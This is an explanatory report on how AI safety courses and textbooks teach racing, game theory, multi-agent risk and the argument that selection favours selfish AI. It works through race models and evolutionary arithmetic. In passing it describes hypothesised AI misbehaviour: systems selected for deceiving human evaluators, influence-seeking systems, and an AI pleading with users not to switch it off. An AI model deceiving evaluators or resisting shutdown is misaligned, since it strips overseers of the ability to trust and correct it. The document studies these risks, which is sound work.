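# Game theory, racing and multi-agent risk in AI safety courses

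## What these modules teach and how to compare them

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many newcomers enter the field through a university class or an online course from a non-profit such as BlueDot Impact or the Cooperative AI Foundation. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, also publishes a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, by its director, Dan Hendrycks.

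Most of this teaching covers how a single AI system could acquire a goal its makers did not intend, how it could deceive them, and how they might find out. But some harms require more than one actor. Two companies may each shorten their safety tests because each expects the other to. Two trading programs may together cause a market crash even though each is doing what its owner wants. Careless AI products may gradually displace careful ones until hardly any careful ones remain.

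Courses often group all of these into a single module, meaning a week, chapter or lecture on one subject. In the CAIS textbook, that module is the chapter *Collective Action Problems*, whose summary covers rival developers and nations, conflict between AI systems, and the spread of AI through society. The chapter also discusses a bolder thesis from Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), that competition acts on AI systems much as natural selection acts on organisms and favours the selfish ones. The main thing to find out is how widely this evolutionary argument has spread to other people's courses.

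### Rivalry, interaction and selection

The actors in a rivalry are people and organisations. Developers or states race when they cut back on safety or caution to avoid falling behind rivals in building AI. Racing is a collective action problem, in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been. Social scientists studied such problems long before AI. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) sorts the remedies into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community, and thinks no single one fits every case. He also separates races from plain coordination, such as settling on a common technical platform, where the parties' interests mostly agree and the problem is easier.

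Texts use the terms "racing" and "collective action problem" differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates the two and uses "collective action problem" only for failures of cooperation such as free-riding, in which everybody would benefit from safety work but each party waits for the others to do it.

Multi-agent risk is harm that comes from the interaction of several AI systems and would not come from any one of them alone. It can arise even if the systems' developers are on excellent terms. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an assistant loyal to a single user, whose best move may be to exploit everyone else's restraint. If a great many people use such assistants, the social norms and worries about reputation that normally curb selfishness may stop working, even though no assistant has malfunctioned. Encounters like these are usually mixed-motive settings, in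 which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both aim for a deal, but at different prices.

Selection concerns a whole population of AI systems over time. It can happen even if the systems never interact and none of them changes, as long as people or other AI systems copy some kinds more than others. The textbook's appendix on evolutionary game theory (*App. E*) mentions evolutionary pressures on AI developers as well as on the systems. A race between companies can therefore drive selection among their products, which may be why teachers treat racing and selection as one topic. A course can still spend weeks on one without covering the other.

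### Two developers, two options

In game theory, a game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. For example, two AI developers, A and B, can each be careful and test their system fully before release, or be hasty and skip tests to release sooner. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

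| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A is hasty** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 5 by being hasty, since it then reaches the market first. If B is hasty, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being hasty. A does better by being hasty whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both are hasty and each gets 1.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. A developer that became careful on its own would drop from 1 to 0. Both developers would prefer the cell with 3 each, but neither can reach it alone. Moving there would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a collective action problem, and the textbook's section *Game Theory* uses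 it to explain why AI races might continue even if all parties agreed that they risked catastrophe.

Neither developer here is malicious or misinformed, so explaining the danger to them again would change nothing. Changing the payoffs would. A fine of 3 for haste cuts the lone hasty developer's 5 to 2 and turns mutual haste from 1 into −2, and care becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. (Repeated meetings between the same players can also change the answer.)

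A race is a prisoner's dilemma only if its four payoffs fall in a particular order, and it is disputed whether the real AI race has that order. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a blog post by a philosophy teacher, offers a small model. Winning the race is worth W, losing it is worth −W, and a catastrophe in which the winner loses control of its AI is worth −D. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is better than the 0 from a mutual pause only if q is below W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10%.

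Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt with two Nash equilibria, one where both sides pause and one where both race. Both sides prefer the pause. The developers' table also becomes a stag hunt if only the 5 drops to 2. An agreement in a stag hunt needs no punishment to hold, though each side still has to be sure that the other has stopped. However, the threshold is sensitive to the values chosen. One reader of the post objected that victory might be as good as catastrophe is bad, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Presenting racing only as a prisoner's dilemma therefore builds in an assumption about how hard an agreement would be.

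### Selection without a decision

Natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970. Individuals vary, later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from (inheritance, which Hendrycks prefers to call "retention"), and some variants multiply faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three because there will be many different systems, new ones will build on old ones, and some will spread more widely. The textbook's section *Evolutionary Pressures* adds that systems may spread because they merely seem useful. Inheritance may be richer in AI than in animals, because an AI system can pass on improvements it has learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models how passing on learned improvements changes the speed of adaptation.

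In an industry with 90 cautious AI agents and 10 reckless ones, the reckless agents can become the majority without anyone choosing that outcome. Suppose firms copy the agents that bring in business, so that in each round the number of cautious agents is multiplied by 1.1 and the number of reckless agents by 1.3. After one round there are 99 cautious agents and 13 reckless ones. After ten there are about 233 and 138, and the reckless share has risen from 10% to 37%. Reckless agents become the majority in round 14 and make up 76% after 20 rounds.

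The arithmetic is standard in evolutionary theory. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives the general formula, in which a type's new share is its old share times its growth rate, divided by the population's average growth rate. In the first round the average is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 1.12, so the reckless share becomes 0.10 × 1.3 / 1.12, or 11.6%. The result does not depend on population size, so if the industry had room for only 100 agents and firms discarded the surplus at random, the expected shares would be about the same.

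In the game, each developer chooses to rush, but a fine or a credible promise can change that choice. Here, no agent changes its behavior. The cautious agents stay cautious and multiply almost sevenfold, so someone who watched only them would see nothing wrong. Firms choose which agent to copy next without choosing the overall mix, so one developer can make all its own systems safe while the population gets worse.

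The example assumes that copies are exact, that the growth rates hold for twenty rounds, and that nobody intervenes. Exact copying is doubtful once AI systems design their own successors, which may have little in common with them. Harris shows that, without further assumptions, reproductive success in such a population need not rise. But if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's success, his model predicts selection for capability and deception together.

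The largest assumption is that recklessness leads to faster growth. With the two growth rates swapped, the reckless share falls below half a percent after 20 rounds. Both versions have variation, inheritance and differing success, so these three conditions show that selection will happen, but not in which direction.

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, base their objection to Hendrycks on this gap. They argue that dogs meet the three conditions too, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders controlled which dogs reproduced. AI developers have that control today, and market competition need not undermine it. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents. Hendrycks had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that people under competitive pressure select what keeps them competitive, so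 their nominal control makes little difference. The airline example also depends on crashes being visible, since buyers cannot punish recklessness they cannot observe. Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without supervision would be dangerous.

The dispute continued in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. Boudry equates the two with domestication and going feral in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers find even breeding risky because developers breed AI for intelligence, which helps a system escape control, whereas people bred animals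 for traits that left control intact. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds before regulators rely on it.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) add some experimental evidence in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They put twenty agents into a simulated market for arithmetic. All ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each agent receives. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. Answers took about 310 tokens at first, so a typical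 agent went bankrupt in its fifth round. A new agent then replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

Over 25 rounds, token use fell by about half. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, although the market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. The surviving prompts contained instructions to answer at once and show no working, and models make more mistakes on this kind of sum when they write less. In a second market, which fined agents for wrong answers but did not charge for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%. In a control where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, which was not a statistically significant change, so the rewording of prompts cannot explain the fall in accuracy in the first market.

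The agents never learned the payment rule and got no feedback, which rules out scheming. The result is good evidence that selection can change a trait nobody aimed at, but weaker evidence for the evolutionary argument as a whole. Pilgrim and colleagues wrote the copying rule themselves and liken their design to an evolutionary algorithm. The winning agents were also cheap and useless, which is far from seeking power.

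### Grading the courses

Each course gets one letter, the highest on this scale that its materials support.

| Grade | What the course does with the subject |
|---|---|
| (a) | It makes the evolutionary argument required reading |
| (b) | It offers the argument as optional reading, or mentions it |
| (c) | It teaches selection from other texts |
| (d) | It teaches only racing or game theory |
| (e) | It teaches none of these |

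Grades (a) and (b) are evidence that the argument spread, but grade (c) is not, because a teacher can come to the topic of selection through biology or economics without having read Hendrycks's paper.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's course is clearly an (a). Its section *Mixed Motive Settings* marks each item as required or optional, gives a time in minutes, and requires 15 minutes of reading from Hendrycks. But the letter is coarse, because it doesn't show that the assigned pages stop before his list of the three conditions. A participant can therefore finish the reading knowing his scenario of selfish AI but not how to test it.

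Syllabuses are imperfect evidence in other ways. Some course platforms require a login, and their public pages may show only module titles. An outsider can then confirm that a course covers racing but cannot rule out a reading on selection within a module, which makes low grades less certain than high ones. Organisers also revise their pages without notice, so a saved copy shows only what a page said on that date. One copy of the CAIS textbook's website numbers *App. E* as 14.1, and another numbers it as 13.1. Syllabuses also don't record what people said in class. A lecturer may spend an hour on selection under the heading "competition", or assign Hendrycks's paper to criticise it.

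## The first reading lists, 2021 to 2023: racing without a module of its own

AGI Safety Fundamentals began as preparation for a reading group in Cambridge. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as people can.) Newcomers to the group got lost, and experienced members kept explaining the same basics. So Dewi Erwan of the local effective altruism group and Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student, designed a course to teach those basics. The course moved online because of the pandemic, and by late 2021 a single round had around 150 participants and 25 discussion leaders. A later round ran from February to April 2023, according to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, and by then the same team was called BlueDot Impact. In October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism was also directing other groups to the technical curriculum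 and its companion on governance, so the choice of readings mattered well beyond the original course.

Neither the 2022 technical curriculum nor the 2023 governance curriculum had a week on racing or multi-agent risk. Both subjects appeared in readings for weeks on other topics.

### The technical course in 2022

Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* has seven weeks of reading, plus an optional introduction to machine learning and a final project. Ngo marked each text as core or further reading and estimated how long it would take. By these estimates, the core texts take about 645 minutes in total, not counting one full paper that participants chose for themselves in week 4.

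Weeks 1 and 2 cover what AGI is and how a system could end up with the wrong goals. None of their core readings are about competition. Week 1 includes an optional podcast transcript titled "AI: racing towards the brink", but Ngo recommends it as a general introduction to the risks of AGI.

The first relevant core text is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a 20-minute reading in Week 3, which covers how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe. Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes two slow disasters. In the first, AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure, such as profits or reported crime, but no better at pursuing what people care about. Those measures gradually come to determine what society does, and people lose the ability to change its course. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, and they do well because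 behaving helpfully is a good way to gain it. They cooperate until some shock makes cooperation pointless, and then many of them fail at once.

Christiano compares training in the second story to competitive economies and natural ecosystems, which also produce patterns that expand at the expense of everything else. This is an argument from selection, as Hendrycks's would be four years later, but Christiano's selection happens mainly inside the training process, whereas Hendrycks is concerned with a market in which firms copy some systems more than others. Ngo presented the two stories as examples of two training problems, a badly chosen training signal and a wrongly learned goal. In one exercise, he also compared influence-seeking AI to profit-seeking companies and asked which of the mechanisms that restrain companies would also restrain AI. Boudry and Friederich's later argument about airlines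 is one possible answer.

The further reading for week 3 includes *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), a 45-minute essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. "Multipolar" means that many actors have power. An agent-agnostic process leads to roughly the same result whoever takes part, because if one participant drops out, another does the same job. In Critch's main example, companies automate their management as well as their labour. Chief executives who refuse to automate lose business to those who accept. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

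No AI system in this story has to turn against the company that runs it. Critch concludes that making each system serve its owner would not be enough, and that researchers should study the process as well as the agents in it. Christiano disagreed in the discussion below the essay, arguing that systems that really served their owners would see the disaster coming and help them negotiate a way out. Who is right depends largely on whether good advice is enough to solve a collective action problem. Better advice would change nothing in the developers' game above, though advisers who could also write and enforce contracts might change the payoffs.

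Weeks 4 to 6 are about training AI on human feedback, supervising it on hard tasks, and looking inside neural networks. Week 5 does include a game, in "AI safety via debate", where two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Researchers set up this competition as a tool to keep an AI honest.

Week 7 covers governance, careers and mathematical theories of agency. Governance gets two core texts of 25 minutes each. In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that intense competition pushes people to sacrifice safety for performance, and can lead them to sacrifice any other value that lowers performance. Ngo also assigned the first two sections of Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the only core text mainly about conflict and cooperation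 among powerful AI systems and the parties behind them. Clifton uses game theory to ask why such parties might fail to reach a bargain that would be good for all of them. One reason is that they cannot make believable promises, and Ngo set an exercise on this problem.

Two other readings also belong to the subject. The politics section of Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), a 120-minute reading, covers what could start a race between states or companies, how dangerous it would be, and how the parties might avoid or end it. A 40-minute paper by Critch from 2016 gives a method for programs that can read each other's source code to cooperate reliably. It was listed under agent foundations, the theoretical part of the week, so a participant looking for material on cooperation could easily have missed it.

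The readings by Christiano, Dafoe (2020) and Clifton take 70 minutes in total, or 11% of the core reading. This overstates the share spent on these topics, because the first two also cover much else. Clifton alone accounts for about 4%.

### What moved in and out

The late 2021 edition gave all of week 7 to governance, with 125 minutes of core reading. In 2022 Ngo cut this to 50 minutes and kept Clifton's piece. In 2023 governance got a full week again, but BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* lists Clifton's piece as optional, with the comment that knowing how AI agents could cooperate may be an important precursor to governance work.

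The new required text was *Racing through a minefield* (2022) by Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky imagines a developer that wants to be careful but has less careful rivals. It may set off a catastrophe itself if it goes too fast, but someone else may do so first if it goes too slowly. He looks for actions that ease this conflict between speed and caution. BlueDot Impact's summary lists alignment research, threat assessment, avoiding races, selective sharing of information, global monitoring and defensive deployment (using safe AI to protect against dangerous AI). The summary also links to a post on race conditions "(or lack thereof)", a sign that the organisers did not regard the race as a settled fact.

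An older essay by Karnofsky weighs a "caution" view of AI against a "competition" view, in which the most important thing is who develops the technology first. The essay was not a core reading in the 2022 technical course or the 2023 governance course.

Critch's essay may have been more prominent at first. The undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from an early version of the Cambridge syllabus, lists it as one of only two required readings in week 4. The list also requires the pages on AI politics from Dafoe's 2018 agenda and includes "Open problems in cooperative AI" and "Multi-agent safety" as optional texts. The adapters give Cambridge all the credit, but they could have made Critch's essay required themselves. By 2022 the essay was further reading, and in 2023 BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* on goal misgeneralisation still listed it as optional.

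Christiano's essay was required twice in 2023. BlueDot Impact's *Resources* for the second week attribute its first story to "the reward misspecification problem", meaning that developers reward the wrong behaviour. In the third week, the essay illustrates an AI that learned the wrong goal. The optional readings for that week include a commentary by Sam Clarke, and BlueDot Impact notes beside it that the first story "depends heavily on coordination failures driven by capitalism". A student who did only the required reading would have attributed the story to faulty training, without learning from Clarke that it also needs competing firms that keep using the faulty systems.

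### The governance courses

The first governance course followed within months of the technical one. Its announcement, *AI Governance Course*, set out eight weeks of readings and a four-week project, at two to four hours a week. The organisers started the course because no introduction to the field combined breadth, depth and career advice and could also take large numbers of people. They later removed the original reading list from the announcement as outdated.

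The 2023 edition is much better documented. Reynolds, in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's copy of the core readings, gives the time for each week:

- **Week 1, machine learning (100 minutes):** nothing on racing as a subject, though one text covers AI and national security.
- **Week 2, catastrophic risks (80 minutes):** a news article on how AI agents such as Auto-GPT were speeding up the race in generative AI.
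- **Week 3, challenges in achieving safety (80 minutes):** no core text mainly about competition.
- **Week 4, standards and regulation (100 minutes):** none.
- **Week 5, non-proliferation (100 minutes):** Karnofsky's minefield essay, next to texts on computer chips and on recruiting technical talent.
- **Week 6, international agreements (100 minutes):** an introduction to models of government and cooperation.
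- **Week 7, other proposals (60 minutes):** Dafoe's 2018 agenda and Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022).
- **Week 8, careers (75 minutes):** none.

Only the week 6 introduction teaches game theory itself. In it, BlueDot Impact collected short videos on basic models and added notes on how the models might apply to AI. According to the notes, players in a prisoner's dilemma need different incentives, whereas players in an assurance game (another name for the stag hunt) need credible signals of cooperation. BlueDot does not say in the notes which of the two games the builders of unsafe AI are playing.

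They also raise a problem that the two-by-two table leaves out. Whoever gets advanced AI first may be unable to promise convincingly to share the benefits, which gives everyone else a reason to keep racing. BlueDot Impact suggests, as an ambitious speculation, that the parties could build AI in a joint project, since institutions that share power are unusually strong commitments. But states worry about relative gains, so a government may refuse a deal that would make it better off if the deal would help a rival more.

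Grace, who studies forecasts of AI, challenges the assumption that developers are in an arms race at all. She makes the point behind the threshold W/(W + D) above, that a rival's progress is no reason to hurry if winning would probably destroy the winner. Dafoe's agenda probably got less attention than its place on the list suggests, because Ngo estimates that it takes 120 minutes to read, and all the core readings for that week together were allotted 60.

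The reading lists barely cover multi-agent risk. *Unit 3* of BlueDot Impact's governance course includes the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* as optional reading. The article discusses how developers could keep their systems from getting into costly conflicts with each other. They could build separate but compatible systems or a single joint one. The joint system looks better for the world, but the article gives at least weak reasons why developers would prefer separate ones.

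The table follows the main texts through four lists. "Not required" leaves open whether a text appeared somewhere in the longer optional lists.

| Text | Adapted early syllabus | Technical, 2022 | Technical, 2023 | Governance, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2019) | required | required | required | optional |
| Critch (2021) | required | optional | optional | not required |
| Clifton (2019) | optional | required | optional | not required |
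| Dafoe (2018) | partly required | optional | optional | required |
| Dafoe (2020) | absent | required | required | optional |
| Karnofsky (2022) | absent | absent | required | required |

Between 2022 and 2023, then, the technical course swapped a required text on how powerful agents bargain for one on how developers race.

### A race model that none of them required

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, in 2013, years before the lists above. It is not required reading on any of them, nor is it in Ngo's further readings. The model is short enough to work through here, and the essays on those lists would not lead a reader to expect its result.

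A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's own s, whatever safety levels the other teams chose. If it is unsafe, the result is a disaster for everyone.

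A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Two teams are bitter rivals, with e = 1 and μ = 2. In the first case, neither knows either team's capability. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Each unit of that chance is worth e × s, the difference between winning and losing to a rival. Lowering safety also raises the risk of disaster by d in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1 if that number is larger. Here it is 1, so both teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero.

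Now both capabilities are public, with team A at 1.5 and team B at 1.2. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and B could overtake it with a safety level of 0.1. B would do so, because losing is worth nothing to it. A therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which gives it a score of 1.2 that B cannot beat even with no precautions. A wins, and the risk of disaster is 70%. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, again with a maximum of 1.

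In between is the case where each team knows only its own capability. The equilibrium safety level is then c/(e(n − 1) + 1), which for two bitter rivals is half of c. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster with e = 1 and μ = 2 works out as follows:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

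More teams make the race more dangerous here for two reasons. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has a smaller chance of winning against four rivals than against one, so it loses less by making its own AI unsafe. When capabilities are public, the average gap between the best team and the second best shrinks from 0.67 to 0.33, and the leader's safety shrinks with it. However, more teams don't always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.1 and μ is 1, adding a third team to a race between two lowers the risk from about 39% to 37.5%. The best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two, and with so little enmity it uses much of that advantage to be safer.

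Surprisingly, information about rivals can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows how close its rival is knows how much safety it has to give up, whereas a team without that information has no particular rival to respond to. The model covers only information about capabilities, in a single race without agreements, so this result is not a general argument against openness between developers. The model leaves out inspections that show whether a rival is keeping a promise. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* covers these, with required reading on verifying rules for large training runs.

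BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* (2023) describes one approach in which a cautious coalition of countries uses export controls, information security and immigration policy to stay ahead, and uses its lead to reduce risks. This matches the leader's rule in the model's public case, where a bigger lead allows more safety. But the rule takes the lead as given, and efforts to extend the lead may convince the other side that it is in a race and raise the enmity, so that any given lead allows less safety. A second approach in the course, widening the coalition through treaties, would address the enmity directly.

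### Were the courses built around a single AI system?

The technical course mostly dealt with aligning a single AI system. A discussion question in 2022 quotes Christiano's definition of alignment, in which one AI tries to do what one operator wants. A follow-up question asks how to extend this to a group of people, but no question asks about a group of AI systems. Dafoe divides AI risks into misuse, accident and structural risk, the last of which arises from the situation actors are in. Ngo writes in his notes that accident risks include the misalignment risks "which we've been discussing for most of the course".

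The late-2021 edition required only the sections on timelines and incentives from *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long report that sets out a complete argument for catastrophe from AI that seeks power. It did not require the later sections on externalities and competition between developers, or on competition for power among AI systems and people.

But the designers did not overlook the problem. Ngo kept Clifton in the core readings when he cut governance to 50 minutes, and the note on Critch in his further readings mentions "serious coordination failures". The governance course dealt with many actors, though these were almost always states and companies. Neither course gave much room to how AI systems interact with each other.

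The designers' reasons were mostly practical and had little to do with the merits of the subject. Ngo said in 2021 that he had asked himself what would have helped his past self most. He used existing texts partly because other effective altruism programmes at universities did so, and partly because he had no time to write many new ones. He expected the course to be most useful to people with a technical background. BlueDot Impact explained in 2023 that one week was too short to cover governance in depth, and sent interested participants to the governance course. Splitting the material this way probably reduced coverage of multi-agent risk in particular, because the subject is too technical for a course on regulation and treaties and doesn't fit a course that follows one system from training to failure.

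The 2021 and 2022 lists could not have included the evolutionary argument, because Hendrycks did not publish it until March 2023. On the scale above, the technical course still narrowly earns a (c) for Christiano's comparison with economies and ecosystems. The governance course from the third quarter of 2023 could have used Hendrycks's paper but did not make it required reading, and its core texts support a (d).

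## Two textbooks: a full chapter and a few lines

Ngo and BlueDot Impact built their courses from other people's essays, so they could only teach what somebody had already written. Textbook authors have more freedom. Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* has an 84-page chapter on collective action problems, the longest in the book. Its governance chapter is 49 pages. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), the online textbook of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), has nine chapters, none of them about game theory, conflict or selection.

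### Games, cooperation and conflict

Chapter 7 of the CAIS textbook has 34 pages on game theory, 14 on cooperation, 15 on conflict and 14 on evolutionary pressures. It starts with the prisoner's dilemma and then covers repeated play between the same players.

If both players know which round is the last, repeating the game doesn't change how they play. Haste in the last round has no later consequences for them, so both are hasty there. Caution in the round before can't change that, so both are hasty in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But if the players are unsure whether another round will follow, cooperation can be rational.

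The two developers' payoffs above show how much uncertainty this takes. Suppose each developer stays careful until the other is hasty, then is hasty in every later round. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. Staying careful is then worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, while a hasty release is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good if δ is one half or more. A developer that expects the first very powerful AI to end the contest would put δ much lower, and repeated play would then not sustain cooperation.

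Hendrycks applies the models to climate change, public health emergencies and the failures of democracies before turning to AI races between companies and between militaries. He ends the game theory part with extortion, which he fears could persist in a population of AI systems once it takes hold. In the part on cooperation, he links each mechanism that makes animals and people cooperate to a risk, such as nepotism or favouritism towards one's own group. He concludes that making AI systems cooperative would not be enough.

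The part on conflict rests on bargaining theory. Fighting is costly for both sides, so there is normally some deal that both would prefer to a fight. In the book's example of a lawsuit between a customer and a store owner, any settlement between $14,000 and $34,000 suits both. (An expected award of $24,000 and legal costs of $10,000 a side would give exactly this range.)

Rational parties may still fight because they cannot trust each other's promises. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance next year. Today A would accept any share above 50 and B would concede up to 70, so they could agree. But next year B would concede at most 40. If B cannot commit to keeping the deal, A does better to fight now and expect 50. Hendrycks thinks that sudden progress in AI could shift power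 in this way, and that this may lead the US to doubt today's agreements with China about AI regulation.

He adds three more causes of conflict. One side may gain by striking first. The prize may be indivisible, like a training system that would let its owner dominate the world but would lose its value if rivals split it. Or the parties may misjudge each other's strength, so that each demands more than half. (The print edition slips here, with an unexplained payoff table next to what looks like a drafting note.)

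The weakest passage is about envy. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems may compete for social standing because they envy people or each other. He says envy persists in humans because it is linked to evolutionary success. That explanation applies to AI systems only if they evolve under similar pressure, a question the chapter discusses last.

### The evolutionary argument in the textbook

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks bases his case on the claims that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. He supports the second claim by arguing that competition and selfish behaviour may weaken human safety measures, which would leave the surviving designs subject to natural selection. He is blunter in his lecture slides for *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), where he calls some misalignment "inevitable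 given natural selection".

The textbook section reverses the order and first argues that AI evolves. It begins with examples of things that evolve without genes. The tune of "Twinkle Twinkle" has survived since the eighteenth century because it is catchy, while most songs of its time have disappeared. Headlines that attract clicks also multiply, even if they make readers miserable, so something can spread well without being good.

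After the three conditions for selection comes the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price derived in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is a trait and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Cov(ω, z) measures how far individuals with more of the trait also have more offspring than average. The last term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted toward parents with more offspring.

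In the industry of 90 cautious and 10 reckless agents, let z be 1 for a reckless agent and 0 for a cautious one, so that the average of z is the reckless share. The covariance is 0.10 × 1.3/1.12 − 0.10, or 0.016. The last term is zero because the copies are exact, so the share rises from 10% to 11.6%, as before. If developers find and repair a fifth of the reckless agents at the end of the round, the last term becomes 0.116 × (−0.2), or −0.023, and the share falls to 9.3%. Selection still favours recklessness, but repair outweighs it. Developers would have to repair about 14% of the reckless agents to keep the share level in that round.

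Hendrycks points out that the equation does not explain why a trait leads to more offspring. It applies equally to birds and car designs, and to meek and ruthless AI.

He then argues that AI meets the three conditions. On variation, he quotes his own 2023 paper, in which he expects many useful AI systems to spread gradually and doubts that a single one will suddenly take over. Retention is easy to meet, since it requires only some similarity between one generation and the next. On differing success, he notes that a system that is easy to switch off may spread less than one that has become embedded in critical infrastructure.

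He turns to selfishness only after this, starting with the biologist Richard Dawkins's view that evolution preserves genes rather than organisms. A gene can spread at its host's expense. Mitochondrial DNA passes only through mothers, so a mitochondrial gene may spread by increasing the number of daughters, even if the surplus of females harms the rest of the genome. Hendrycks extends this view to information in general, including the code and design ideas that developers carry over from one AI system to another.

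He draws two risks from it. The first is that parts of an AI system may work against the whole, as when an agent hands pieces of its goal to sub-agents that replace that goal with their own. He supports this only by analogy, with examples ranging from gut bacteria to the OpenAI board's attempt to fire its chief executive in 2023. The second risk is selfishness, which he defines as spreading one's own information at the expense of others. Selfishness in this sense doesn't require malice. For example, a parasite called the lancet liver fluke makes ants climb stalks of grass, where sheep eat them. An AI system that causes mass layoffs, or pleads with its users not to switch it off, may likewise count as selfish without understanding what a human is.

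To show why altruism loses, he imagines foxes that share all their food. In a famine, one fox steals from the common store, and her offspring survive while others starve. Over time, thieves replace sharers. He argues that this happens faster when competition is harsher.

He suggests that society could reduce the competitive pressure on AI developers, or change what makes an AI system successful by selecting against harmful selfishness and for systems that faithfully assist people.

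The argument also appears earlier in the book. Chapter 1 has five pages on evolutionary pressures, under the heading of the AI race. The chapter shares its title and subject with *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. The overview's part on natural selection draws heavily on Hendrycks's earlier paper.

CAIS also runs an online course on the book. The table of contents on the book's website, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, links to the course and its curriculum but does not show which sections participants must read. The web page for the chapter, *Collective Action Problems*, has discussion and review questions. Its further reading list includes the seven works from the print edition, among them the 2023 paper, and adds "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI".

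### Which step the critics reject

Boudry and Friederich accept the three conditions and that AI development meets them. They object that "natural selection" changes meaning halfway through the argument. Hendrycks needs only the three conditions to show that AI evolves, but to conclude that AI will become selfish, he needs selection that nobody guides. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, he explained that he ignored the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't matter to the definition, but think it determines which traits will evolve.

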